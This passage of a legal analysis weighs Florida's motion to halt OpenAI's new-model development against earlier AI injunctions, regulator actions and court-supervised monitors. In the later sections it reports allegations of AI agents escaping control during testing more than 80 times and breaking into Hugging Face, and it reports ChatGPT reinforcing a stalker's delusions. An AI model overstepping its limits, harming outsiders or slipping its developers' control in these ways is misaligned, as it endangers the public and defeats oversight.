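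Altman has more grounds to object, because under *Doe v. Thompson* he can dispute the court's jurisdiction over him for decisions he made in California in his corporate role. In *Garcia*, Character.AI founder Noam Shazeer again asked to be dismissed for lack of personal jurisdiction. The dead boy's mother filed her opposition on 8 September 2025, which she cites in her Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025). The parties settled four months later.

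Altman did not lose this defense when the case moved to federal court. But under Florida's rules, a defendant who leaves it out of the first response to the complaint normally loses it, so he will have had to raise it early, probably before any hearing on the injunction.

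## How new this kind of relief is

Florida has claimed less novelty for its motion than for its lawsuit. The Florida Attorney General called the June complaint the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) also reported that it appeared to be the first of its kind. In the motion, the state's lawyers call the request "rare" because they think the defendants have endorsed it, not because it is the first of its kind.

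The development clause appears to be the first request by an American government for a pretrial court order halting a company's work on new AI models. No earlier American example had surfaced by 5 December 2026. But regulators in Ireland and Brazil had already acted against particular kinds of AI training in 2024, and private plaintiffs had asked courts for several of the other measures Florida requested.

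| Request | What it targeted | Development or use | Who would supervise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Song lyrics in training data and in the chatbot's answers | Both | The judge, if the two sides disagreed | Agreed order on guardrails, but judge refused to restrict training |
| Irish Data Protection Commission v. X, 2024 | Training on Europeans' posts | Development | The commission | X promised to stop |
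| Musk v. OpenAI, 2024–2025 | OpenAI's restructuring and business deals | Neither | Nobody named | Judge refused |
| Hawaii resident v. OpenAI, 2025 | Offering ChatGPT in Hawaii | Use | Not reported | No order reported |
| Consumer group v. Meta, Germany, 2025 | Training on public posts | Development | The court | Court refused |
| Brunell v. OpenAI, Vermont, March 2026 | Changes to OpenAI's models | Development | Nobody named | Judge refused |
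| Doe v. OpenAI, California, April 2026 | One man's account | Use | The judge | Judge granted a short order |
| Florida v. OpenAI, September 2026 | New models and how ChatGPT treats users | Both | An unnamed third party, for new models | No ruling reported |
| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT's design and, in some suits, self-improving models | Both | Not reported | No ruling reported |
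| Nonprofits v. five AI companies, November 2026 | New models | Both | Not reported | No ruling reported |
| California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | Training and testing without adequate safeguards | Mostly development | Not reported | No ruling reported |

### Requests about how people use ChatGPT

The one clear success against OpenAI concerned only one user's account. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe said that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her, and that he was about to leave a mental health facility. Judge Harold Kahn, in San Francisco, ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs and to keep his account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

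California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Doe had evidence of death threats, and the order placed almost no burden on OpenAI because the company had already suspended the account. Florida could no longer make a similar argument once OpenAI's September pause ended.

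Doe's lawyers also kept their early request narrow. In her complaint, she wants OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy and from writing psychological analyses of identifiable people, and to add safeguards against reinforcing delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The five requests in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) concern the man's access, his logs and warnings to possible victims, and include none of those design changes. Florida, by contrast, asked for more before trial than it had listed in its complaint.

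A Hawaii resident made a much broader request, suing in federal court to keep OpenAI from deploying its products in the state. The resident explained the suit in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. In October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The judge almost certainly did not grant the request, because an order removing ChatGPT from a whole state would have been national news.

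Other private plaintiffs have asked for safeguards as part of a final judgment. In *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a Canadian woman whose daughter died seeks an order requiring "reasonable safeguards" for other users. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents asked for quarterly audits by an independent monitor, so Florida was not the first to propose outside supervision of OpenAI.

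### Requests to stop changes at OpenAI

Seth Brunell's case in Vermont is the closest earlier attempt to control OpenAI's models themselves. Brunell, who had no lawyer, believed that four beings called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember existed in OpenAI's software and that an update would destroy them. He asked the court to stop the update before hearing from OpenAI.

Judge Daniel Richardson denied Brunell's motion the same day. In the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026), he wrote that Brunell could not bring claims on behalf of someone or something else, and that Brunell's own loss seemed to be financial. He was willing to hold a hearing once Brunell had served OpenAI with the papers. The ruling is a poor guide to Florida's motion, because a state attorney general has clear authority to sue and OpenAI has had notice.

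Elon Musk made a much more serious attempt in late 2024, when he and two other plaintiffs asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company, discouraging investors from backing its rivals, or making certain deals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied every request in March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she objected that the plaintiffs wanted the lawsuit's main relief "with a cursory record, and without the benefit of a trial".

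Her ruling gave little weight to newspaper articles about OpenAI's dealings with investors, calling them "classic hearsay", and Florida's lawyers also rely on a news article, from Axios, for their largest number. She offered an early trial on the most important claims. A Highlands County judge who was worried about OpenAI's agents but doubted the development clause could also offer one. Even an early trial may come too late to prevent the disputed conduct. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, before Musk's claims reached a jury.

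### Attempts to stop AI training

The closest earlier government request came from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which in August 2024 asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. The commission used an urgent procedure to seek an order before there was a final decision on whether the training was legal. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and it made that commitment permanent in September, so the court never had to rule.

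In July 2024, Brazil's data protection agency ordered Meta, without going through a court, to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed. The agency lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to explain the practice better and make opting out easier.

In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta planned to begin, because on a quick review it thought the training was probably lawful.

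All three disputes concerned data. X and Meta could still develop any model with other material, and the regulators relied on detailed privacy laws that specify when a company may use personal information. Florida wants to restrict the training itself, whatever data OpenAI uses, and has no comparable law to support the restriction.

The most useful American case is a copyright suit that Universal, Concord and other music publishers filed against Anthropic in 2023 because its chatbot, Claude, could reproduce their lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction covering both Claude's answers and the training of future models. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the two sides that resolved the part of the request about Claude's answers. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers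 found the guardrails were failing, they could notify Anthropic, and the judge would settle any remaining dispute.

An American court had already approved guardrails on future AI models before trial, but Anthropic had agreed to them, and they governed a single, easily checked behavior. When Judge Lee ruled on the contested part in March 2025, she refused to restrict training. She found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and that their request did not make clear enough which songs it covered. Anthropic would have struggled to know which lyrics to leave out, and OpenAI would have a similar problem knowing which models are "new".

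### Regulators and AI products

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data and the absence of any age check. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator then listed the changes it required, and the service returned on 28 April with a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to training on personal data and a question about the user's age.

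Italy's data protection authority did in four weeks much of what Florida wants for children. It could do so because it had a specific law and its own staff, and could set conditions without persuading a judge. It left OpenAI free to develop new models. In early February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it had taken similar action against Replika, a companion chatbot, largely because of the risks to minors.

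The nearest equivalent in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has mostly acted after the harm was done. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and in 2021 it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with them. That settlement and a later one with Weight Watchers show that an American agency can make a company give up a trained model. But both companies had misused particular data, and they remained free to build other models.

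Rite Aid's settlement in December 2023 restricted future conduct more directly. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said that false matches had led employees to follow and accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for that purpose for five years. If it starts again, it must test for errors and stop if it can't control the risks. Like Florida's clause, the order makes a technology conditional on safeguards, but Rite Aid bought the technology rather than developing it.

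In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to halt new commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models and to require independent assessment before any future release. The request contained the central idea of Florida's clause three and a half years earlier, although it was a private group's petition to an agency and concerned the release of models rather than their training. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023 but never ordered a halt.

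### Outside monitors at Microsoft and Philips

Microsoft's antitrust case is the best-documented example of outside experts supervising a software company's products. It began with a failed attempt to restrain the company before trial. In December 1997 a federal judge barred Microsoft from requiring computer makers to install its web browser with Windows 95 "or any successor version". He also appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master.

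An appeals court threw out both decisions in June 1998. Microsoft had received no proper notice that the judge was considering a preliminary injunction, and the judge had handed too much of the case to Lessig. The appeals court also warned of "the undesirability of having courts oversee product design". That remark came from an antitrust case and would not bind Florida's judge, but OpenAI could strengthen its argument by quoting it.

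The later arrangement, which lasted, was a technical committee of three software experts, created by the final judgment of November 2002 after a full trial and a settlement. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and had to let it examine source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. The selection procedure solved the problem of finding someone both sides could accept, a problem Florida's clause leaves open.

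The committee could investigate complaints and propose solutions, but it could not approve or block a version of Windows, and the government could not use its findings as evidence to enforce the judgment. Most of the judgment was supposed to last five years, but the judge extended parts of it much longer, until May 2011, mainly because Microsoft was slow to produce accurate technical documents for other companies. If OpenAI had to wait for similar work before training a model, the delay could easily outlast the lawsuit.

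Medical device law has a closer example of stopping work until an outsider approves it. In April 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania approved an agreement between the government and Philips Respironics, whose breathing machines contained foam that could break down and release particles. Philips had to stop selling new sleep apnea machines in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration decided it had met a list of requirements. It also had to use independent experts to check its work.

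That is very nearly the structure Florida wants. But federal law already set manufacturing standards for the machines, an agency experienced in applying them made the final decision, and Philips consented. Florida would be asking a judge both to write the standards and to impose the structure on an unwilling company.

### The biotechnology experiment that a court stopped

Courts have occasionally halted research before trial because of its possible dangers. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to reduce frost damage. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed much of genetic engineering, sued the university and the National Institutes of Health, which had approved the experiment. In 1984 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the experiment and barred the agency from approving any other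 deliberate release of engineered organisms.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld the first part, agreeing that the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects of the potato experiment, as federal law required. It reversed the second because it saw no basis for stopping every future experiment in advance. The scientists carried out the potato experiment in 1987, after further review.

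The bacteria case supports Florida's request better than any of the AI cases. The court stopped the work until someone had examined the risk, even though nobody had shown that the bacteria would do harm. However, the plaintiffs relied on a statute that required such an examination, and the order that survived covered only one planned experiment. A Florida judge could similarly restrict one type of training run, such as one that gives agents live internet access, while refusing to stop new models in general.

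### The suits that followed Florida's motion

Other states sought similar relief within seven weeks of Florida's motion. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Most of their allegations resemble those in Florida's June complaint, but some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

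Those demands cover fewer models than Florida's clause, but OpenAI would find their condition much harder to meet. An outsider can check whether a guardrail works, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model shares human values, so a strict judge might never lift the restriction.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that OpenAI introduced in August ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI can cite that product as a less drastic alternative to Florida's proposed ban on minors.

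On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they challenge include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

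The nonprofits are suing five companies, so they avoid OpenAI's complaint that Florida has singled it out. But they have weaker standing to sue than Florida does, because a private group has to show that it lost something. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, but a judge may well decide that they chose to do so.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November and, unlike Florida, built his case around the agents from the start. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It alleges that OpenAI protects its released models but deliberately omits or removes those protections while training and experimenting. It also alleges OpenAI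 learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

Bonta wants penalties, an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. There is no report that he has asked for a pretrial order or a halt to new models. OpenAI's spokesperson responded much as he had to Florida, saying that California was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

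The complaint's most important new allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, it fills a gap in Florida's evidence, in which only the Hugging Face break-in clearly came from a test. Florida could ask OpenAI for the same records, but it may have to press for them, because the complaint says OpenAI answered California's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

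Bonta is a more natural person than Uthmeier to seek limits on training. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, which removes most of the dispute about one state controlling work in another. Bonta's theory is that unsafe testing itself endangers the public, so he doesn't need to connect the testing to a chatbot subscription. A Florida judge might reasonably let a California court supervise OpenAI's laboratories and deal only with ChatGPT's customers in Florida. That would be less attractive if the California case moved slowly, since agents can do damage anywhere in the meantime.

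### Expert reaction

Legal scholars seem to have written very little about Florida's motion. By 5 December, no published assessment by a named law professor had surfaced, and most of the public argument came from Uthmeier and OpenAI.

The closest scholarly criticism concerns Doe's case. The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that her lawyers had not considered whether the order would interfere with the man's ability to use ChatGPT to create speech. He argued that OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, but that the First Amendment applies when a court makes it do so. He was also troubled that the man had no chance to be heard, though he accepted that the man's alleged crimes complicated the question.

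His objection is stronger against Florida's proposed ban on minors, which would cut off a very large number of teenagers who are not parties to the case and whom nobody has accused of anything. The objection is much weaker against a rule about how OpenAI trains its agents, because no user would lose access to anything.

The nonprofits make the clearest argument for halting development in their complaint, which Swenson quotes. They say that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. That is partly right. A drug company needs federal permission to test a new medicine on people, even years before selling it, but it can generally invent and study dangerous compounds in its own laboratory without permission. OpenAI's agents have shown that some of its experiments can affect outsiders, so the comparison supports controls on those experiments. It gives less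 support to a ban on building models at all.

### Which parts have precedents

Florida's requests about advertising and children's data are ordinary consumer protection. A ban on minors is less common, but Italy's regulator and Florida's social media law provide partial examples. Microsoft's technical committee is a good precedent for an outside monitor. The agreement with Anthropic shows that a judge can enforce guardrails on models that do not yet exist.

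No clear precedent combines a halt to all new models with an unwilling defendant, no final judgment, and a general consumer law as the only legal basis. Relying only on a general consumer law is probably the most serious problem. In Ireland, Brazil, the Philips case and the potato experiment, a statute already set out what the company or agency had to do, so the court or regulator could stop the work until those requirements were met. FDUTPA sets no such requirements for training an AI model.

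Judges have long adapted injunctions to new technologies, so a new kind of request can still succeed. But in *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges could not use a preliminary injunction to freeze a debtor's unrelated assets, because English courts had no such power when the federal courts were founded. The Court left the creation of new remedies to Congress. That ruling does not bind Florida's courts, and FDUTPA expressly authorizes injunctions, but a cautious judge could follow the same reasoning and leave a licensing system for AI models to the legislature.
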